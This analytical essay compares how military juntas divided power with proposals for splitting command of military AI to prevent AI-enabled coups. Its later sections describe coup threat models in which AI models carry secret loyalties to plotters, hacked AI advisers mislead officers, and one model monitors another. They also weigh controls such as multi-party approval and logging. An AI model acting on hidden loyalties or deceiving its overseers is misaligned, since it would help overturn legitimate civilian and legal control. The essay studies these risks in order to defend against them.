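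Later work separated collegial from personalist military rule more carefully. *Regime and Leader Instability Under Two Forms of Military Rule* finds that only collegial regimes are unusually unstable, and that this is because they are more likely to democratize rather than because they give way to another dictatorship more often. Leaders of collegial regimes were more likely than other autocrats to lose office, both by regular procedures and by force. Officers who removed one of these leaders in a coup usually kept the regime, as Peru's generals did in 1975.

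Collegial military regimes also end differently from personalist ones. Using data for 1946 to 2010, Geddes and colleagues report that force ended about 43 percent of the collegial military regimes that collapsed, against more than 90 percent of the personalist ones. Nearly 62 percent of the military regimes gave way to democracy, compared with 36 percent of the personalist regimes. Members of the outgoing regime ran in only 19 percent of the elections that ended military regimes, while incumbents ran in 78 percent of those that ended personalist regimes.

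Collegial military rule may endanger the civilian government that follows it. Kim (2021), in *Previous Military Rule and Democratic Survival*, argues that it leaves behind a more cohesive army than personalist rule does. The new democracy then faces officers who remain organised, politicised and powerful enough to intervene again.

### The first three years

The averages above describe whole regimes, so they do not show when a leader gets away from the officers who chose him. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018), in *Power Concentration*, a chapter of their book *How Dictatorships Work*, measured this year by year. They scored each dictator between 0 and 1 on an index of personalism, which combines eight signs that he has gathered power at his colleagues' expense:

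- He personally controls the security police.
- He has created a paramilitary force outside the normal chain of command.
- He controls promotions in the armed forces.
- He has imprisoned or killed officers without a fair trial.
- He controls appointments to high office.
- He has founded a new party to support the regime.
- He chooses the members of the ruling party's executive committee.
- That committee merely approves his decisions.

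One argument is that the leader of a group that seizes power has to share it if the other members can act together, because they can then credibly threaten to remove him. If they belong to rival factions, he can bargain with each separately. When he excludes one, the others are more likely to compete for its posts than to defend it, and each accepts a smaller share because it would otherwise get nothing.

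The study had to measure the army's unity before the coup, since a leader can cause divisions afterwards. It used the first leader's rank as a clue. In a disciplined army, junior officers who carry out a coup hand the leadership to a senior general, because they do not expect generals to obey a captain. If a major or lower-ranking officer becomes head of state, the army was probably already divided. The study also treated a seizure of power by popular uprising as a sign of division, because a united army would have either stopped the crowds or removed the ruler itself.

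Among first leaders who faced a highly factionalised army, 54 percent increased their personal power in their first three years, compared with 38 percent of other first leaders. The average increase on the index of personal power was 0.14 points in the divided armies and 0.07 in the more united ones. After ten years the increases were 0.23 and 0.12. This measure of factionalism is crude because it identifies only the most extreme cases, and an army under a general may also be badly divided. The measured difference is therefore probably smaller than the true one.

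Leaders who had gained a lot of power by the end of year three kept gaining it between years four and ten, while those blocked early did not catch up. A regime's first leader gained power faster than his successors. Geddes and her co-authors think this is because the first leader's colleagues have no experience of bargaining inside a dictatorship and take time to see what his first decrees and appointments will lead to.

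Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, in *Personalism in Dictatorships*, divided the same eight signs into a military and a civilian group and found that new dictators focused more on the military side, although control of both sides tended to grow in parallel over the first twenty years. This probably makes it more important for a junta to protect promotions and the security police than ministries. Argentina's commanders protected promotions well because each service chose its own chief, but Chile's let Pinochet take control of the secret police within a year of the coup.

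### Short regimes and successful divisions

Collegial regimes last little more than half as long as personalist ones, but this doesn't show that dividing power fails, because a regime's length is a poor measure of whether its officers kept their leader in check. Ecuador's council governed for less than four years and then left as promised, without any of its members becoming a strongman. Guatemala's army governed for much longer after its three-man junta had collapsed.

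The same problem affects a comparison in the 2018 chapter. First leaders whose personalism scores were in the top third during their early years stayed in office for 14.7 years on average, compared with 7.8 years for those in the bottom third. Part of that gap may reflect strongmen's success in defending themselves. Another part comes from colleagues limiting a leader's time in office, as they had intended. Brazil's officers, for example, would have considered it a success when a president left at the end of his term, but he counts as a short-lived leader in this comparison.

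The averages can also mislead because some regimes begin as juntas and become personalist later. Geddes classified such a regime by its later, usually more stable period, so its collegial years count towards the personalist average. A former junta enters that average only if it survived long enough for one man to take it over.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that one junta in ten falls each year, whoever controls it, and that half of those still in power after four years then come under a strongman. From any point, a surviving junta can expect another ten years, so:

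average length under a strongman = 4 + 10 = 14 years

The juntas that stay collegial include all those that fell in the third or fourth year. Leaving out any that fell sooner, they last about 10.6 years on average. Strongmen have no effect on a regime's life in this example, yet they appear to add more than three years to it. The real gap between 8.8 and 15.1 years is larger, and Geddes's personalist group also includes civilians who never belonged to a junta, so the trap probably explains only part of her result.

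It also means that 8.8 years is not an estimate of how long a division of power lasts before it breaks down, because the military group excludes any junta whose division failed early and whose leader then ruled for decades.

Short-lived juntas are also missing because Geddes excluded regimes that lasted less than three years, to leave out periods of instability and brief interventions. She notes that the vast majority of the excluded cases were military, and that the political scientist Eric Nordlinger, who included them, found an average duration of only five years. The exclusion is reasonable for studying how established regimes end, but it is a serious loss for studying how often officers fail to share power, because many failures probably come in the first weeks.

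Even data without a three-year rule can miss short-lived juntas. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) point out in *New Data Set* that a regime may survive its leader's fall because someone else from the same group replaces him. They therefore count regimes, so a junta can come and go within a regime without appearing in the data. Researchers also record who is in power only on a set date each year, which is 1 January in this dataset and 31 December in a rival one. Guatemala's junta of 1982 existed on neither date.

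Datasets also define military rule differently. According to Geddes and colleagues, one major dataset counts 1,737 years of military rule across all countries between 1946 and 2008, while theirs counts 575. The larger count includes rule by any dictator who had ever been a military officer, except those who served only in the Second World War. The smaller one includes only regimes in which other officers could constrain the leader. Two studies of "military rule" may therefore cover largely different governments.

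Chile is the best-known disputed case. In 1999 Geddes placed its regime between the military and personalist types, while Barros argues from the junta's records that the regime was collegial. The dispute hardly affects the averages. Adding Chile, which had sixteen and a half years of military rule, to the 31 military regimes would raise their mean duration from 8.8 to 9.0 years.

The yearly index improves on fixed labels because it can track the rise and decline of a leader's power. But none of its eight indicators covers whether the head of the navy could block a law. Pinochet would score high because he controlled army promotions and the secret police, and the veto that Barros considers decisive would not lower his score.

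The hardest problem is that officers choose their own rules. A united army with strong habits of seniority is more likely both to write down a division of power and to enforce it. If its leader then stays in check, the reason may be the army's unity rather than the rules. None of these studies can separate the two, because the rules were not assigned at random.

### Juntas formed since 2020

The personalism data stop in 2010, so the military coups since 2020 in Myanmar and several African countries offer a rough test of the argument. The table compares four of the resulting juntas, each in power for at least two years by the end of 2025.

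| Country | Leader, with his rank when he took power | His fellow officers | His term at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | Senior General Min Aung Hlaing, February 2021 | One prominent junta member received a life sentence in 2023 | No fixed end |
| Mali | Colonel Assimi Goïta, after the coup of August 2020 | The four other leading colonels kept senior posts | Five years from 2025, renewable without an election |
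| Burkina Faso | Captain Ibrahim Traoré, September 2022 | He overthrew the junta's first leader | Five years from July 2024 |
| Niger | General Abdourahamane Tchiani, July 2023 | Other generals kept the defence and interior ministries | Five years from March 2025, renewable |

Mali's officers came closest to sharing power. Five colonels led the coup and then took or controlled the most important posts, including defence, security and the chair of the appointed legislature. In May 2021 the interim president, Bah N'Daw, left two of the five out of a new cabinet. Goïta, then vice-president, had N'Daw arrested within hours and took the presidency. The colonels had protected one another's shares of power, but in doing so they gave one of the five the top office.

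Goïta's closest colleagues have not limited how long he can hold power. The 2020 rules set an 18-month transition and barred the transitional president from running in the election that was to follow. In July 2025 the legislature, led by another of the original five, gave Goïta a renewable five-year term without an election. A month later the government arrested dozens of soldiers, including two generals from outside the original group. His closest colleagues may still have been able to refuse him things in private. The minutes of Chile's junta showed that its commanders could do so, although outsiders had thought they could not.

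In Burkina Faso, Lieutenant Colonel Paul-Henri Damiba took power in January 2022. Eight months later, officers led by Captain Ibrahim Traoré overthrew him, blaming him for failing to contain jihadist insurgents. By the test of rank, Traoré's army was highly factionalised, and the theory predicts that he would gather power quickly. He has added new rapid-intervention battalions, and his government has repeatedly said it foiled plots. In January 2026 Togo arrested Damiba and sent him back to Burkina Faso, where the government accused him of planning another coup.

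The announcements are weak evidence that officers can restrain Traoré, because a ruler can invent or exaggerate a plot to justify a purge. Even a real coup attempt may help him if it fails. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda cite research showing that a failed coup gives a dictator a reason and an opportunity to weaken the people around him.

Tchiani's case fits the theory less well. He was a general, and two other senior generals kept important ministries, yet he secured a five-year presidency only 20 months after the coup. He had commanded the guard of the elected president he overthrew. His colleagues may have supported the long term because it kept them in office too. They could replace him when his term ends, but the term is renewable, he faces no competing candidate, and Niger's charter does not require him to leave then.

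The heads of Myanmar's navy and air force at first had seats in the junta, as service chiefs did in the South American juntas, but both were subordinates of Min Aung Hlaing. As commander-in-chief, he commanded all three services and could replace their chiefs, so neither man had the independent position of Admiral Merino in Chile. Min Aung Hlaing was due to retire on turning 65 in July 2021, but the junta dropped the age limit. It repeatedly extended a state of emergency until July 2025, then renamed itself and prepared elections under his control.

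Elsewhere, rules against self-promotion also failed. Guinea's transitional charter of 2021 barred members of the junta from standing for election. A new constitution in September 2025 dropped the ban, and the junta's leader, Mamadi Doumbouya, won the presidency that December. Gabon's coup leader, Brice Oligui Nguema, had won an election in April 2025.

These officers may have restrained their leaders less than Argentina's did partly because few of them commanded a service of their own. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger are landlocked and have no navy to balance the army, and their air forces are small. A colonel who runs a ministry there depends on personal allies in the same army as the president, much as Ríos Montt's two colleagues did. In Sudan, one member of the junta commanded a large separate force, and this led to a war.

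It is still early to judge the youngest of these governments. General Videla was president, army commander and a member of the junta for more than two years before he gave up two of the three positions. But his time in the junta had a fixed limit and an admiral insisted on it, while by the end of 2025 no leader in the table had left office at the end of his term.

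## Dividing command of military AI

The officers in these juntas kept power only while soldiers obeyed them. Velasco lost Peru's presidency when the regional commanders backed another general, and Galtieri lost Argentina's when his own generals stopped supporting him. Military AI (systems that plan, advise, select targets or operate weapons for armed forces) may weaken this check, because a commander whose weapons operate themselves needs fewer people to obey.

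Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They consider AI systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons design, planning and hacking. They think the most likely plotters are the heads of AI companies, heads of state and military officials. Plotters might get the armed forces to adopt systems that openly obey one leader, or systems that seem to obey the law but are secretly loyal to the plotters. They might also keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to build their own weapons or hack into other people's.

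### What the proposals would require

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose ensuring that "no single individual can control enough military AI systems to stage a coup". They suggest either passing orders through several officials in the normal military hierarchy or requiring approval from several high-ranking officials, possibly with a veto for judges.

In the hierarchy, junior officers would each control a small group of autonomous weapons, and a general could use a large force only by giving orders to those officers. Under joint approval, a large force could act as a single unit, but orders to it would take effect only after several people approved them. Bigger changes in strategic objectives could require more people to approve.

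The same authors want armed forces to use AI from several independent developers. Buying weapons from several manufacturers would not be enough, because they might all rely on one developer's models. The authors also want military AI to refuse illegal orders, and each autonomous weapon to have a remote off-switch that does not depend on a neural network behaving as expected. More tentatively, they suggest that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could put down an uprising. They say they are very unsure which specific rules would work best.

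Forethought's 2026 article *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* adds a proposal to limit how much autonomous force any one person may command. It also recommends that several parties approve orders, and that weapons have geofencing, software that stops them from working in certain places. Neither text sets a figure for the limit or names the officials who would approve orders.

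### Who commands and buys military AI in the United States

In the United States, the chain of command for operations runs from the president through the secretary of defense to the heads of the combatant commands, each of which covers a region or a function. The army, navy, air force and other services recruit, train and equip the forces. The service chiefs do not command those forces in operations, so an American naval chief has much less independent power than Admiral Merino had in Chile.

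No officer below the president and the secretary commands all military AI, but the government is building more central organisations for it. On 30 September 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*) and a four-star command (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that it should begin work in late 2027 and will focus on advancing autonomous and robotic capabilities across the services. This focus does not necessarily mean that it will command every autonomous weapon.

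Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that each service will also set up its own component. The plans are still changing. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described new guidance two months after Hegseth's announcement. SOUTHCOM, the combatant command for most of Latin America, set up its own smaller autonomous warfare command in April 2026.

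The buying of unmanned systems is already more centralised than their command. In June 2026 Hegseth created a single manager for unmanned systems, who reports to the deputy secretary. Under the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), the manager directs most programs for smaller drones, robot boats, ground robots and the software that lets them act alone or in swarms, but not current major acquisition programs. The manager can shift budgets, set technical standards and stop the fielding of a system, but has no authority over forces in operations.

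The civilian heads of the services sit on a board that advises the manager. The deputy secretary chairs it and settles budget disputes, so no service has a veto like those in Chile's junta. Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Pentagon’s New Drone Czar* notes that the Senate had proposed a combatant command for robotics three weeks before the memo.

According to DefenseScoop, the department asked for $54.6 billion in research and development money for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in fiscal 2027, more than 240 times what the group received the year before. The new manager now oversees that group.

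President Trump set the general policy in June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He ordered agencies to adopt AI faster, buy it from multiple vendors, and ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must generally end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate these policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

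The main rules on autonomous weapons are in Pentagon directive 3000.09, last rewritten in 2023. The Department of War summarised its central requirement as being that the weapons are designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senator Gallego (2026) noted in a letter to Hegseth that the directive also covers geographic limits on use and the ability to terminate an engagement. He was worried because Trump had given the department 90 days to update it.

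*US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), by the campaign group Human Rights Watch, argues that a Pentagon memo of January 2026 apparently dropped the requirement for human judgment. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed putting the requirement into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A law would matter because the Pentagon can withdraw its own directive at any time.

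### How the proposals compare with the junta devices

The aim in both Forethought texts is to stop one person from gathering enough force to overpower the rest. The officers in Buenos Aires, Santiago and Brasília had the same problem, though neither text proposes juntas as a model.

| Device | In the juntas | Closest proposal for military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Equal numbers of ministries for each service in Argentina | A limit on the autonomous force one person may command, and several AI developers |
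| Consent | The signature of every service on each law in Chile | Approval of orders by several officials, perhaps with a court's veto |
| Terms | Fixed presidencies in Brazil | Sunset clauses for a government AI project |
| Separate forces | Navies and air forces outside the army's control | Different weapons reporting to different officers |

Fixed terms are the weakest match between the juntas and military AI. Forethought's 2026 article suggests sunset clauses only for a government-led AI project, not for commanders. A government could go further and give each commander access codes that expire on a set date. Brazil's fixed terms depended on generals agreeing to leave, but an expired code would stop working whether or not the general agreed. However, whoever issued the new codes would have great power over every commander, and a code that expired during a battle could be disastrous.

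A more basic difference is that nobody stood above a junta, whereas an American general answers to an elected president, who answers to courts and Congress. Dividing command protects the president from an ambitious general without weakening civilian control. But protecting the country from an ambitious president would require giving some officials the right to refuse his orders. That conflicts with civilian control, which normally means that the armed forces obey the president, and the history of juntas doesn't show how to reconcile the two.

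Suppose, then, that a government copied the juntas and gave the army, navy and air force each its own autonomous force. This would prevent a coup only if several things were true:

- No service's share is large enough for a coup.
- Each service really controls its own share.
- Members of the services would resist a seizure of power.
- The rivals would notice the attempt in time.
- The country can tolerate the deadlocks that follow.

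### How much force a coup needs

If a fifth of a country's autonomous force is enough for a coup, dividing it equally among three commanders leaves each of them with a third. The country now has three possible usurpers instead of one. With five equal commands there are five, because each has exactly a fifth. Only with six does every share fall below the threshold:

number of equal commands needed = smallest whole number greater than 1 / t

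Here t is the share of the force that is enough for a coup. Two commanders might also conspire, so the government needs more than 2 / t commands to keep every pair below that share.

| Share enough for a coup | Commands needed to rule out one plotter | Commands needed to rule out any two |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 4 | 7 |
| One fifth | 6 | 11 |
| One tenth | 11 | 21 |
| One twentieth | 21 | 41 |

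The shares must also be equal in military force, not just in posts or votes. Argentina's services had equal seats in the junta, but if the threshold had been a fifth of all military personnel, both the army and the navy would have exceeded it.

Past coups suggest that a very small share of a military can be enough to seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that plotters have succeeded with a few battalions when they could keep other forces from intervening. In May 1961, about 3,600 of South Korea's roughly 600,000 troops, or 0.6 percent, took Seoul. If that share is enough, a government would need 167 equal commands to keep each one below it.

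Those 3,600 men could not have beaten the rest of the army. They won because it stayed out, partly because President Yun Po-sun feared a civil war and would not order it to attack. In Niger in 2023, the presidential guard detained the president, and the army's command sided with the guard the next day, saying it wanted to avoid bloodshed. The share of the force that a plotter needs therefore depends mostly on how the rest responds, and even a third may be too little if the others fight at once.

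For that reason, adding commands can backfire. A commander with a sixth of the force is less able to seize power than one with a third, but is also less able to stop someone else from seizing it, and would need allies before resisting anyone. Each of the six would also prefer that another take the risk, as the officers under a rising dictator did. Six commands is the minimum that satisfies the arithmetic, but it may not give the best protection.

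Any limit also needs a unit of measurement. A thousand small drones near the capital may matter more in a coup than a squadron of robot ships at sea, and counting vehicles would not show this. Forethought's 2025 report argues that a machine's capabilities matter more than its intended use, so general-purpose robots that someone could quickly turn into soldiers should count too. The report also warns that AI could speed up weapons production enormously. If it does, a commander or company safely below the limit in January might be well above it by March.

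### Who controls a service's share

Massera could rely on the Argentine navy because its sailors' careers depended on the service. An autonomous force has no such tie, and control of it belongs to whoever holds the access codes, writes the software updates or can replace the model. A navy might own a thousand drones and still depend on another organisation for access codes, updates and replacement models.

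American policy encourages shared software. The unmanned systems manager directs work on autonomy, AI and swarming software for all the services, and sets common technical standards. NSPM-11 directs agencies to make AI technologies available across the national security agencies where possible, and to set up joint exchanges of data and models. These are sensible ways to save money and let the services fight together, but they also mean that one corrupted update or stolen set of codes could affect the army's and the navy's drones at the same time.

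Open standards also make it easier for an armed service to replace one developer's model with another's, so it depends less on any one developer. Common standards for how machines communicate are therefore less worrying than a common model or a common channel for updates.

The threshold applies to developers as much as to commanders. Suppose again that a fifth of the force is enough for a coup, and that each developer's models have a 5 percent chance of containing a secret loyalty. Both figures are invented. If three developers each supply a third of the force, any one of them could be enough:

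chance that at least one is compromised = 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14.3 percent

With a single developer the chance was 5 percent, so moving from one developer to three makes the country less safe. With six equal developers, no single one is large enough, so at least two would have to be compromised and loyal to the same plotter. The chance that two or more are compromised is about 3.3 percent if the cases are independent.

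Six developers may be hard to find. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote in April 2025 that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. They expected rising costs to reduce the number of leading developers. An armed force that insisted on six would probably have to give some units weaker models.

Alternatively, with as few as two developers, one developer's model could operate the weapons while a rival's monitors them and can stop them. A secret loyalty in the first model could then lead to misuse of the weapons only if the second model shared it or missed what was happening. This resembles Chile's unanimity rule more than Argentina's quotas. The arrangement fails if the same earlier AI system helped to build both models, or if one developer is so far ahead that its models can deceive the other's.

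NSPM-11 only partly divides command of military AI. It requires multiple vendors, but mainly to avoid dependence on any one of them and to get the best models quickly. A department could comply by buying from four companies while using one company's model for nearly all its weapons.

The two sides also disagree about what a supplier should be able to refuse. Forethought's 2025 report recommends contracts in which both the company and the government can veto especially dangerous uses. NSPM-11 treats a company's ability to block a system as a danger to soldiers. Anthropic and the Pentagon have already had a dispute of this kind, over Anthropic's refusal to allow its models in weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement. Both positions have some merit, because a company that can switch off a weapon can stop a general's coup but can also help one by disabling the units that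 would have resisted.

Commanders, like their machines, have to be independent. General Leigh's veto in Chile gave him little power once his three colleagues agreed to remove him. American service chiefs are easier to remove because the president needs nobody's consent. In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the chairman of the joint chiefs and the head of the navy on the same evening. This is ordinary civilian control, but it means that requiring a service chief's approval would do little to restrain a president.

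A federal judge's veto might do more, because the president cannot dismiss judges. But Chile's courts are a discouraging precedent, because officials could deny that secret arrests had happened. A judge would need access to the orders themselves and technical help to understand them.

### Whether anyone would refuse

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law, and soldiers went to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that they had received orders to drag members out of the chamber and had not done so. Yoon denied giving such orders. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 members voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn.

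Forethought wrote in a 2026 article that these refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe. This seems right, although the officers' testimony needs some caution because several were facing charges and had reason to present themselves as reluctant. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, it partly credited the Assembly's quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their duties half-heartedly.

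A soldier who doubts an order can move slowly, ask for clarification or claim that he could not find the place he was sent to, without having to decide at once that his president is a criminal. Such half-hearted obedience is hard to reproduce in a machine, because a weapon built to behave this way would be defective. AI that simply follows instructions would remove this kind of resistance, and AI that refuses illegal orders would replace only part of it.

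The loss would be serious, because officers in a leader's own service were often the ones who stopped him, as they did with Onganía, Velasco and Galtieri. The navy and air force could delay or embarrass an army president, but they rarely brought him down. A country that automated its army and relied on the navy to restrain it would give up the stronger of the two checks.

But obedient systems would also obey officers resisting a coup. An admiral in 1976 had to wonder whether his sailors would fire on Argentine soldiers, whereas a plotter in the army would know that an admiral with autonomous ships had no such doubt. Counterbalancing works through the threat of resistance, so obedient systems could make it more effective, but they could also make a fight more likely once a coup began.

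Rival commanders might also have more reason to resist than in the past. Usurpers used to need other officers after taking power, so a promise to leave them in their posts was fairly believable. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that someone who seized power with AI could later replace even close allies with loyal machines. A commander who expected this would gain little from standing aside. But commanders would not always foresee this, and a plotter could still offer them an immediate reward.

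The hierarchical design puts junior officers between the general and the machines so that people can still refuse orders. It probably comes closest to what worked in South Korea. Its weakness is that it preserves jobs that automation makes unnecessary. If one person can direct ten thousand drones, a department under pressure to save money or react faster will ask why it employs two hundred officers to do it. The limit on autonomous force per person would need to be set in law to keep those positions from being cut in the next budget.

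The other main approach is to train AI to follow the law. Such a system would refuse to attack the legislature even if every officer in the chain of command agreed to the attack. The 2026 article proposes this for government AI in general, but leaves open which laws the AI should follow and how it should judge whether an act is likely to break them.

Chile shows how difficult it could be to have military AI follow the law, because the commanders began rewriting the law to suit themselves the day after the coup. A machine that followed the latest published law would have obeyed the junta within a day, but one that refused every law of doubtful origin would be deciding for itself who governs the country.

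Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar do not claim to solve the problem of who should interpret an AI's rules. If the AI defers to the people who wrote the rules, those people gain too much power. If it defers to a committee of interpreters, the committee could stage a coup. If it relies on its own reading of the text, someone may find a loophole. They recommend testing systems in advance on as many strange and controversial cases as possible.

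A ban on firing at people inside the country would need less legal judgment, but it would still have to define "foreign invaders". The proposed version allows autonomous weapons to fight foreign invaders inside the country, and a president could call his opponents foreign agents.

Running the same model on every weapon creates a further risk. In Seoul, many officers made separate decisions, and enough of them held back. A thousand weapons running one model would all make the same decision, so stopping any of them would depend on a single legal judgment being right. Using several models, trained by different developers on different principles, would restore some variety. Commanders would dislike this, since they want to know in advance what their weapons will do.

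### Whether rivals would notice in time

A rival can intervene only if

time to detect the attempt + time to respond < time the plotter needs to take control.

A plotter who relies on soldiers has to recruit other officers, any of whom may talk, and then move troops in public view, which is slow. South Korea's legislators had time to climb over fences and vote. If the soldiers had been able to empty the National Assembly building within 20 minutes, they would have finished before most of the members arrived.

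Automation could greatly shorten the time a coup takes, since a commander who needs no accomplices doesn't have to meet with them in secret. In one scenario in the 2025 report, officials with exclusive access to the best hacking tools disable some military systems and take over others at the same time. In another, they hack the AI adviser that most officers use and send all of them the message that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Separate commands would not help much if all the commanders relied on the same adviser to decide what to do.

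Exclusive access to the newest models makes this worse, since defenders cannot easily detect what they have never seen. According to Forethought's 2026 article, a recent executive order gives some parts of the American government access to new frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. That lead may matter if AI progress becomes as fast as Davidson and his co-authors expect, though it is short by the standards of ordinary procurement.

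AI systems also leave better records than human conspirators do. The article recommends logging the government's use of AI and automatically reporting suspicious behaviour to courts or congressional committees. For a military force, the logs would also have to reach the other commands quickly. Argentina's three commanders each had their own staff to monitor the other two, and it could be similarly useful for each service to read the others' orders as they are issued. This would only work if the service under suspicion could not edit or delay its own logs.

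Sharing so much information would make the services more vulnerable to foreign spies, so a government would probably have to limit it. Rival services would most need records of orders to use force at home, unusual movements near the capital, and changes to the software that controls permissions.

### What deadlock would cost

Argentina's junta fought the Falklands War without an effective joint commander because it had never wanted one. Lacking one would be a greater handicap with autonomous weapons, because drone swarms and missile defences may have only seconds to react, which is too little time for three officials to meet.

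Approval does not have to be so slow, though. Several officials could approve a mission's purpose, area and time limit in advance, and leave the commander free to fight within those bounds. The proposal to require more approvers for larger changes in objectives fits this approach.

The voting rule also makes a large difference. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each official independently has a 95 percent chance of approving a lawful order in time and a 10 percent chance of approving an unlawful one.

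| Rule | Lawful order goes through | Unlawful order goes through |
|---|---|---|
| One official decides | 95% | 10% |
| Two of three must approve | 99.3% | 2.8% |
| All three must approve | 85.7% | 0.1% |

Requiring approval from two of three officials is safer against a coup than relying on one official. It also blocks fewer lawful orders, because a colleague can stand in for someone who is asleep or out of contact. Requiring all three to approve is by far the safest against a coup, but it blocks one lawful order in seven. The advantage of both rules depends on the officials deciding independently. If one president appointed all three and can dismiss them, they may well all approve the same unlawful order.

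A government could let one commander control military AI abroad but require the consent of everyone who shares command before it is used at home. Getting that consent takes time, and delay is most dangerous when a foreign enemy attacks and least dangerous when someone wants to send armed machines into the country's own cities. Geofencing could help enforce the boundary, provided the commander could not alter the map or feed the weapons a false position.

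This would not have hindered Argentina's officers in the Falklands, and it would protect citizens better than most of the juntas' arrangements for dividing power did. But it would slow the response to an invasion or a large terrorist attack. In its 2026 article, Forethought acknowledges that some safeguards may slow the adoption of AI, and gives most weight to those that do not significantly weaken the country against foreign rivals.

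The result of a deadlock also depends on what the machines do while their commanders disagree. The natural default is for them to stay where they are. That stops a plotter who needs them to move, but it helps one who has a small force in the capital and wants everyone else to stay out, as the officers in Seoul did in 1961. A rule requiring several approvals for an attack may therefore need an exception that lets each command defend the legislature and the courts on its own authority, though a plotter would try to use that exception too.
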